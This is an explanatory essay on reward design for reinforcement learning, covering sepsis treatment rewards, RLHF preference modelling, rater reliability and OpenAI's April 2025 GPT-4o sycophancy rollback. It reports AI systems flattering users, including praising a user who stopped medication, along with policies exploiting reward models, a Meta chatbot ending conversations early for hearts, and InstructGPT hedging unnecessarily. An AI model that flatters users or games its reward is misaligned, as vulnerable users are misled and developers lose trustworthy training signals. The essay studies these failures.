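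The ratio may be defensible because lactate can respond to treatment within hours, while SOFA tends to move more slowly, so lactate may be the better guide to whether the last dose worked. In many windows nobody measures lactate again, so its term is zero, and a large weight might compensate for that. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the paper does not test it.

Later researchers adopted the weights anyway. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) reuses them and cites the 2017 paper, as do Wu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues describe the choice of weights in this field as largely ad hoc.

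Rough weights are riskier here than in MYCIN, where they did little harm, or in Dawes's work, which found that equal weights can predict well. Dawes's formulas predicted outcomes for people whose scores were already fixed, whereas a reinforcement learning policy is trained to choose treatments that change the scores. If the formula gives lactate too much weight, the policy will favour treatments that lower it, even when they make the patient worse in other ways.

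### Tuning by trial and error

Some researchers working on self-driving cars choose weights this way too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Knox and colleagues wrote to research teams to ask how they had designed their rewards, and eight teams described the process. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched how it drove, and adjusted the formula until they were satisfied.

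Knox and colleagues then checked the finished formulas against judgements that nobody would dispute. They could calculate totals for nine of the formulas, and seven of those gave a higher total to a car that drove halfway to its destination and crashed than to one that stayed parked.

They also worked out how much risk each formula would accept. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, a crash scores −50 and staying parked scores 0. Driving then scores better on average than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. By the team's rough estimate, even the most cautious of the nine formulas would have accepted a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The designers had presumably not noticed, because they judged the formulas by how the trained cars drove and not by what the numbers implied.

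A formula tuned in this way may also suit only the algorithm its designer was using. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues confirmed experimentally that a reward can be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works worse with others. They found the same overfitting when they watched experienced practitioners design rewards for a simple simulated task. The practitioners also tended to judge how good each single step was, although the algorithm maximises the total over all steps. The lactate cap looks like a mistake of this kind, because it is sensible for any one window and produces odd results only when the windows are added up.

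Designers of driving rewards can test them in a simulator and revise them after a crash, but sepsis researchers have no equally trustworthy way to see what their policy would do to patients.

### Checking a formula against an expert's ranking

An expert who can't say what a point of SOFA is worth may still be able to say which of two patients had the better week. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use judgements of this sort to test a formula. An expert ranks whole episodes from best to worst, the formula produces its own ranking from the total rewards, and their trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the two agree. If there are no ties, it is

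(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

Their example uses the driving numbers above and four options: a successful trip (10), a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, staying parked (0), and a crash (−50). The gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the formula ranks it above staying parked, but a sensible person would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

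The same test could expose the problem with the sepsis formula. Even without knowing anything about tanh, a doctor would presumably rank the fast fall in lactate above the slow one, even though the formula does not give it a higher score. However, the test can only find faults that appear in the chosen episodes, and a doctor can rank only a limited number of them.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task was a small simulated world in which a creature has to find food and water and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The participants saw a ranking of 12 episodes and repeatedly chose between two reward formulas. They picked the one that trained the better policy 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas, and 93% of the time when they also saw each formula's coefficient. They also found the work less demanding with the coefficient.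 The researchers produced the ranking from the task's own score, the time the creature spent without hunger, rather than asking a human expert. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right, but real doctors' rankings will contain mistakes and disagreements.

A second study came closer to real design work. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a formula for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better landing in 148 pairs of video clips. Six participants saw the coefficient after each change, and five saw only the formula's totals for each pair. Policies trained on the first group's formulas landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group.

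The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The standard error of the second group's average was 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's formula worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The coefficient did not make the job quick, since participants who had it still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

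### Learning the reward from doctors' notes

Doctors already write discharge summaries, which describe how the illness developed, what the doctors tried, and what state the patient was in at the end. Tan and colleagues used these summaries to replace the hand-written formula. They had a language model score each patient's course from 1 to 5 based on the summary. A score of 1 meant a sudden death that better care might have prevented, 3 meant survival with severe lasting harm, and 5 meant a good recovery. They then turned the scores into comparisons between patients and trained a reward model on those comparisons. They used 25,370 intensive-care stays, split between training and testing.

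Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries themselves. The language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.91 and 0.92. This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and the scale makes large misses unlikely, because every death scores 1 or 2 and every survival at least 3. The figures show that the model could apply the scale, but not that the scale is right. The researchers also wrote much of the judgement into the model's instructions. For example, they told it that a new and lasting need for dialysis strongly favours a 3.

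The learned reward followed recovery more closely than the usual formulas did. The table shows the correlation between each reward's total for a patient and that patient's outcome, where 0 means no relationship.

| Reward | Death in hospital | Days free of organ support in the first week | Discharge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from notes | −0.57 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
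| SOFA and lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

The discharge score estimates recovery from where patients went when they left hospital. Its high correlation is partly circular, because the language model was instructed to consider the destination. The figures for organ support are better evidence that the notes contain information that is absent from the other rewards.

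The evidence about the policy itself is harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues measured how far doctors' doses differed from the policy's recommendations. Larger differences were associated with higher mortality, about as strongly as for policies trained on survival or on SOFA and lactate. They were also associated with fewer days free of organ support, more strongly than for the other policies.

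But the policy favoured light treatment for milder cases and moderate treatment for severe ones, so patients who received large doses were almost inevitably far from its recommendations. Vasopressors also count as organ support, so the same patients had fewer days without it. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but that can't account for patients who got worse later. They included a policy that picked doses at random, which showed only weak links with the outcomes. A policy that always recommended light treatment would have been a tougher comparison.

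### Asking a language model to write the formula

Xu and colleagues also used a formula, but had language models write it. The models chose the important measurements and produced the reward as computer code. The design addresses several of the omissions above by giving points for moving towards normal values, giving less weight to old measurements, and deducting points for large doses. Clinicians checked the choice of measurements. The researchers generated many candidate formulas and selected one by how well its totals tracked survival and stable organ function, how much it relied on recent data, and how efficiently treatment produced improvement.

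This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but someone still has to decide what a good formula should correlate with. Automating reward design does not remove the older problem either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods, most of which use language models to revise rewards repeatedly for simulated robots. Later revisions mostly adjusted the coefficients of a weighted sum, much as human designers do. In a task where a robot had to scratch a patient's itch, one policy scored well on the benchmark even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

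### Judging a policy that nobody has used

Researchers usually estimate the value of a sepsis policy by reweighting old records, so that a patient counts for more if the doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. But long records rarely match the new policy throughout. Three days of treatment contain 18 decisions, one every four hours. A policy that agreed with the doctors on 80% of decisions, independently each time, would match a whole record only 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 1.8% of the time. Among patients who survived, the policies that Xu and colleagues tested agreed with doctors on only about 25% to 28% of decisions. The estimates can therefore rest on a small and unusual group of patients, and Raghu and colleagues warned that their own might be unreliable.

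Different estimation methods can also disagree about the same policy. Wu and colleagues used three, and the AI Clinician scored above the doctors on two and below them on the third. SepsisAgent scored above the doctors on all three. Extreme underdoses and overdoses made up 0.22% of its choices, compared with 0.54% of the doctors'. This dosing result is more persuasive than the estimates, because the training did not use the safety rules behind it. The estimates are totals of reward, so they are only as good as the reward.

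The same problem affects Xu and colleagues' most striking result, a reported 77% improvement over doctors' scores on sepsis. Their best policy scored −12.4 and the doctors scored −54.5. They calculated both scores with reward functions written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and the doctors had never tried to maximise those functions. A policy trained on SOFA changes alone scored −13.1, and its margin of error overlaps with the best policy's.

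Tan and colleagues avoided such scores because policies trained on different rewards have no common scale. As a next step, they propose a silent trial, in which a policy recommends doses for current patients but does not influence their treatment. Doctors could then judge its recommendations at the bedside, where they can see what the records leave out.

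## Summaries and chat answers: learning a score from comparisons

Nobody has written a formula that judges a summary as well as a reader can. The usual substitute, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE scores with people's choices between two summaries. The scores matched people's choices about 57% of the time when an ordinary language model had written both summaries, but no more often than chance when a better-trained model had written them. ROUGE is therefore a poor target for training, because it stops working as the summaries improve.

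Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI asked people which of two summaries was better. They trained a reward model to predict their answers, then used its scores to train a policy. Most chatbot developers later adopted some version of this method.

### A backflip from 900 choices

The method took its modern form in work on simulated robots and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Anyone can recognise a scrambled egg, but it is hard to write a reward for making one in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and demonstrations don't help if the robot's body is nothing like a person's.

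Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and picked the clip "in which better things happen". A typical choice took three to five seconds. They could also press "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data. The researchers preferred comparisons to scores because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

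Many of these tasks did not really need human judgement. For a one-legged robot, the instructions put movement to the right first and height second, which is almost a formula. The backflip was a better test, because the researchers had no formula for it. Without spelling out what makes a good backflip, they made 900 choices themselves in under an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

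The researchers had to keep collecting choices as the policy changed. When they collected them only at the start, one policy for the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going endlessly.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

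P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Chess ratings work the same way. The gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other, and equal ratings give 50%. If a fraction P of people prefer A to B, the gap between their scores is ln(P / (1 − P)). When 70% prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and when 90% do, it is about 2.20.

The reward model is typically a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. Training adjusts it to reduce the average loss over all the recorded choices. For one choice, the loss is

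loss = −ln P(winner preferred to loser)

Suppose ten people compare the same two answers and seven choose A. Each vote for A pushes the gap between A's score and B's up in proportion to the probability the model gave to B, and each vote for B pushes it down in proportion to the probability the model gave to A. The gap settles at 0.85, where the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and seven upward pushes of 0.3 balance three downward pushes of 0.7. The average loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for equal scores and 0.73 for an overconfident gap of 2.

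In practice, most pairs get only one person's vote, so the reward model has to estimate how people would have split on each pair from thousands of other pairs.

Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The model also forces all preferences into a single order. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the gaps add up to 1.69, and the model predicts that 84% prefer A to C. Real preferences are sometimes circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If the margins are equal, the best fit gives all three the same score.

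### The raters and their instructions

Stiennon and colleagues hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour. The texts were Reddit posts, about two-thirds of them on relationships, so the raters needed no special expertise. The researchers used their own judgement as the standard. New raters practised on shared examples, and were sometimes told immediately what the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

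In their written instructions, the researchers listed qualities such as accuracy, clarity and brevity in rough order of importance. They admitted that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions" and told raters that they would learn to do this through practice and feedback. The researchers could not fully state their standard, so they taught raters the rest by correcting them, a method Polanyi might have recognised.

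Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. A screening test measured, among other things, how well candidates spotted sensitive content and how often they ranked answers as the researchers did. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers generally told them to skip any request that needed expertise they lacked, which reduced guesswork in the data but also excluded much expert judgement.

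| Who judged | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| Summary raters with one another | 72% |
| Summary raters with researchers, on one subset | 77% |
| Researchers with one another, on the same subset | 73% |
| Researchers with one another, after discussing the pairs | about 95% |
| InstructGPT's screened raters with one another | 72.6% |
| A separate group, hired without the screening test | 77.3% |

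With chance agreement at 50%, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46, which was enough to train on. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 people.

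### What a choice leaves out

A rater's reasons go unused even when the rater writes them down. Stiennon and colleagues' website let raters explain their choices, but the loss used only the choices.

The loss also ignored the nine-point scale on which raters marked their confidence. The Bradley–Terry gap measures how reliably people choose one answer over another, not how much better that answer is. In the earlier heartburn example, suppose 95% of doctors prefer a neatly formatted reply to an untidy one, which gives a gap of 2.94. If only 70% choose the reply that sends the man for urgent care, because the others skim past his mention of the stairs, the gap is 0.85, although his life may depend on the referral. A policy trained on these scores would gain more than three times as much reward from neat formatting as from the referral.

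A pooled score also hides disagreement between schools of thought. Suppose half of a panel of intensive-care doctors favour starting vasopressors early in sepsis, half favour giving more fluid first, and each doctor chooses their preferred plan 95% of the time. The early-vasopressor plan wins 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 50% of the votes, so the gap between the two plans' scores is zero, as it would be if no doctor had an opinion. If the developer instead hires 70% of the panel from the early-vasopressor school, that plan wins 68% of the votes and its score leads by 0.75, although nothing about the medicine has changed. Expert and lay readers of fiction can differ in a similar way, and a pooled score then depends on how many of each the developer hired.

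Ouyang and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested that the average preference may be the wrong target when raters disagree. But to save money, they had only one person judge most pairs, so they could seldom tell from their data where raters disagreed.

### Whether a preference exists

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this kind of feedback may not reflect genuine preferences. They identify three assumptions behind it: that a person has a preference between the outputs, that the task captures that preference, and that combining many people's answers recovers the true signal. They think the field has worked hard on combining answers but neglected the first two assumptions.

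Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of this in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies. On three occasions, one person said "Hello" and got a greeting and an offer of help, and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. When the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs.

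These were ratings, however, and the case for comparisons has always been that people use rating scales inconsistently. Someone who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 can still say that it is better than an insult. A missing preference isn't necessarily harmful either. If people with no opinion choose at random, they split evenly, and the reward model correctly learns a gap near zero. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence choices improved the reward model less than confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out.

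The defence fails when people without a preference all choose by the same irrelevant feature. In Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, 40% of people chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the identical pair on the far left. The version of Bradley–Terry for several options would score the right-hand pair ln(0.40/0.12) ≈ 1.2 higher because of position alone. Developers can cancel an effect of position by shuffling the order, but shuffling doesn't remove the effect of an answer's length or opening words, which Lambert notes can have an outsized influence on the choice.

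Letting raters decline to choose would help. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged raters to mark answers of similar quality as ties but dropped the ties before training, which discarded direct evidence that those answers should get similar scores.

### Whether the task captures it

A rater can have a firm preference but be judging a different quality from the one intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. If each applies their own meaning consistently, repeating the questions would not expose the difference. Instructions can also change what the same person chooses. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

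An earlier OpenAI project on summaries had run into this problem. Its policy wrote summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded with the training, feedback and shared chat room that brought raters into agreement with them. The researchers agreed with each other on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed, which is their best evidence that a comparison can capture a considered judgement. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also lead people to defer to a confident colleague, and the figure doesn't show how much of the agreement came from each.

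Agreement between annotators doesn't help if none of them knows enough to judge. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets, many of them unreliable, and used people and language models to check them. To test how much annotators' working conditions matter, they had the same annotators check three similar batches, each under different conditions. They then measured how much each batch improved a reward model that started with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

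| What the annotators could use | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes, written by language models, on what a good answer needed | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and language models, with rules for using them | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three batches already differed by up to 0.6 points, so unaided judgement may have added nothing. It probably helped so little because most of the comparisons involved facts, code or mathematics. A person who can't run the code has to choose the answer that looks right. Liu and colleagues noted that their annotators were not experts in every kind of mathematics and programming, and that language models were more reliable on such problems.

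In another experiment, however, checking by language models alone added only 0.1 points, while human checking under the full rules added 2.3. Combining people and language models also produced the highest agreement, with 93% on objective questions, compared with 81% for people alone and 75% for language models alone.

The study had no group of specialists working without tools, so it can't show how far expertise would have made up for the lack of them. Several of the benchmarks also test for correct answers, which favours fact-checking, so the results are less informative about questions of taste. Liu and colleagues concede that making annotators follow set guidelines may suppress minority preferences.

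### Whether combining answers recovers it

The figures for summaries fit the optimistic view surprisingly well. Suppose each pair has a better summary, and each rater independently picks it with probability a. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so 72% agreement means that a² + (1 − a)² = 0.72, and a ≈ 0.83. The majority of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time. If a researcher is also right 83% of the time, the majority and the researcher would agree on about 78% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

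But the arithmetic would be the same if 17% of people sincerely preferred the other summary in each pair. Combining votes would then recover only the majority's taste.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a case in which the errors did not seem to cancel. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for various requests, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average, out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

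This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. The people removed may hold a more permissive view and apply it unevenly. The scale may also produce part of the link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Defenders of current practice can add that a more elaborate Bradley–Terry model could estimate each rater's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, but reply that no such adjustment can supply an opinion the rater never had. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

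### What the reward models learned

A reward model can predict people's choices well on average and still be consistently biased. Stiennon and colleagues found that theirs favoured length more than people do. They had people make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

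Training a policy exploits such errors. As Stiennon and colleagues trained policies harder against one reward model, people at first liked the summaries more. Then their approval fell while the predicted scores kept rising, and eventually the summaries the reward model favoured were the ones people liked less. To limit this over-optimisation, the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

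reward = r − β × ln(probability under the new policy / probability under the original model)

With their usual β of 0.05, making a summary 1,000 times more probable adds a penalty of 0.05 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.35. A summary gains more than twice that by winning 70% of comparisons, so the penalty slows the drift but doesn't correct the score.

InstructGPT also picked up a habit of hedging. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came from their own instructions, which had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims.

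The researchers found these faults by chance or because they already suspected them. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a more systematic method developed at OpenAI. ARGO searches for a written rubric that reproduces a reward model's preferences. One language model writes candidate rubrics, and another uses each rubric to judge pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics whose verdicts come closest to the reward model's probabilities.

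Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two chat reward models. One was trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its rubric put concrete products such as code, lists and plans above accuracy, describing them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured a confident tone and accepting the user's premise, which they call mild sycophancy. The other was trained on the choices of people who knew OpenAI's policies well, and its rubric gave more weight to accuracy and following instructions. It also penalised false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. The two groups had seen different questions and answers, so the contrast doesn't only reflect their tastes.

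A third reward model learned from people's choices of which web page looked better. It preferred a more attractive page with broken buttons to a plainer one, because the raters had not been asked whether the buttons worked.

ARGO's rubrics are approximations. The best ones for the ordinary users' reward model matched its choices on about 76% of new pairs, so they missed or misdescribed whatever determined the rest. When Sodhi and colleagues instead fitted rubrics to the users' original choices, agreement was only about 64%, probably because individual choices are noisier than a reward model's predictions. They have not yet shown whether a developer could edit such a rubric, for example by moving accuracy to the top, and use it to train a better policy.

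## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings against testers' unease

ChatGPT's users, like paid raters, can judge its answers, by clicking a thumbs up or thumbs down under a reply. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on those clicks to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Some of the company's expert testers had sensed a problem before the release, but the update had done well on the company's measurements.

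### The release and the rollback

OpenAI's fullest account of the update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each ChatGPT update combines many small changes to training, which OpenAI tests separately before merging. This one included changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, how the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, and how recent its data was. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.

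Users complained at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes someone who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a more worrying case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

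Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The restored version, from late March, was itself too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same of "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They describe harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer, so the April version, which was available for only a few days, can't account for the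 whole problem.

### What a thumb measures

Users know things that hired raters can't, such as whether the recipe worked or whether the answer addressed what they meant to ask. OpenAI had good reason to want that information, and it notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wonders who regularly clicks it, and suspects that it is linked to answers that mainly keep people engaged. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A hired rater has no personal stake in whether a stranger's business plan is brilliant, but the person who wrote the plan does. The man with heartburn in the earlier example might well have given a thumbs-up to the friendly comparison of antacids.

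OpenAI had already trained on user feedback before the April update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to an internal shift towards user feedback. Further passages, quoted by the blogger ziyunli, describe training on users' choices between two responses, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

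### How a second reward can outweigh the first

OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It has not published the rewards or their weights, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a poor business plan, and training compares a candid answer with a flattering one:

| | Main reward | Thumbs reward |
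|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the thumbs reward has weight w, the total is

total = main reward + w × thumbs reward

The candid answer scores 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9w, so the flattering answer gets the higher total once w exceeds 0.5. At w = 0.4, the candid answer leads by 1.00 to 0.96, and at w = 0.6 the flattering one leads by 1.14 to 1.10. The main reward is 0.2 higher for the candid answer in both cases.

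In the same example, changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose w is 0.4 and another team adds a warmth reward, with a weight of 0.2, that scores the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. With only the warmth reward added, the candid answer wins by 0.90 to 0.76. With only the thumbs reward, it wins by 1.00 to 0.96. With both, it loses by 1.10 to 1.12. OpenAI's early assessment was similar. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have tipped the balance toward flattery.

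In practice, one reward may also be much easier for the policy to raise than another. Adding praise to a reply, for example, is easier than making its advice more accurate. Lambert goes further, claiming that reinforcement learning will always raise the simplest reward, and he thinks the thumbs reward was probably too easy to over-optimise.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta has published the weights it used for a similar mixture. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a message a heart (a "Love reaction"). Only about one message in a thousand received one. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and trained three versions of a model with different weights on hearts. They then ran an A/B test, assigning users to the versions at random.

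| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell although its weight never changed. The models became more cheerful, and the one with the highest weight on hearts sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to users who had not finished. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model learned this association, so the policy got more reward by ending conversations early.

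As future work, Han and colleagues suggest combining the rewards differently, counting the hearts only when an answer is already helpful enough. In the invented example, with a minimum of 0.7 on the main reward, the flattering answer would get no credit for thumbs, and the candid one would score higher whatever weight the thumbs were given. This method would depend on the main reward giving flattering answers low scores.

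### The decision to launch

Before a release, OpenAI ran offline tests on fixed sets of prompts, safety evaluations, a small A/B test, and what it called "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved. The April update generally did well on the offline tests, including tests of behaviour. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off.

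OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake of the episode was putting the test results ahead of the testers' vibe checks.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it counted thumbs, preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ought to earn more of them, so a good result confirms that the training worked but doesn't show that thumbs were a good target. Meta's results have the same limitation. Across ten earlier models, Han and colleagues' reward model predicted changes in the rate of heart reactions with a correlation of 0.95, but none of those models had been trained directly to earn hearts, and the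 correlation didn't measure the quality of the answers. Han and colleagues advise using the score only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but the April version had also done better on daily return visits, and people can return every day to a chatbot that is bad for them.

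### The case for trusting the numbers

Testers' unease is often a false alarm. Lambert notes that models often feel odd, and that people looking for a fault can talk themselves into believing a model is either good or bad. Testers also differ from most users, and a new tone may bother them only because they knew the old one. According to OpenAI, some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy. Testers may also be inconsistent, like the clinicians in Goldberg's study, and this may reduce their accuracy more than their insight improves it.

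Another invented example shows how often a sensible tester might be wrong. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault that the measurements miss, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. In 100 updates, they would warn about four of the five faulty ones and 19 of the 95 sound ones, so only four of their 23 warnings, or about 17%, would be right.

Even so, blocking all 23 would be worthwhile if releasing a faulty update was more than about five times as harmful as needlessly delaying a sound one. That seems likely, given 500 million weekly users and a delay of a week or two. It would be better still to investigate the 23 and block only those found to be faulty. Moreover, Goldberg's formula outperformed clinicians who had the same test scores, whereas OpenAI's testers were reacting to something that its tests did not measure.

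### What would have made the unease count

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. These accounts could both be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test. If the employees are right, OpenAI released the update even though some of its staff had identified the fault.

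A sycophancy test would have given the testers a number to compare with the A/B results. OpenAI had research under way but no such test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Under the Model Spec, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A simple test based on this rule would be to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and count how often the facts change. This would have been a start, though it would not have caught faults in the April update such as encouraging someone's anger.

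A later episode shows how a hunch can become a measurement. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that users found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar, which led staff to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. Someone still had to decide whether that increase was large enough to act on, and nobody found it especially alarming. OpenAI traced the cause only months later, to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward favoured outputs that mentioned the creatures. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the same habit.

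The testers also lacked the power to stop a release. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on direct harm by malicious users. Giving testers the power to block could mean only that a release waits until someone has looked into their concern.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence for them was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. In July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

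OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, reported that the company now scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On its offline test, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

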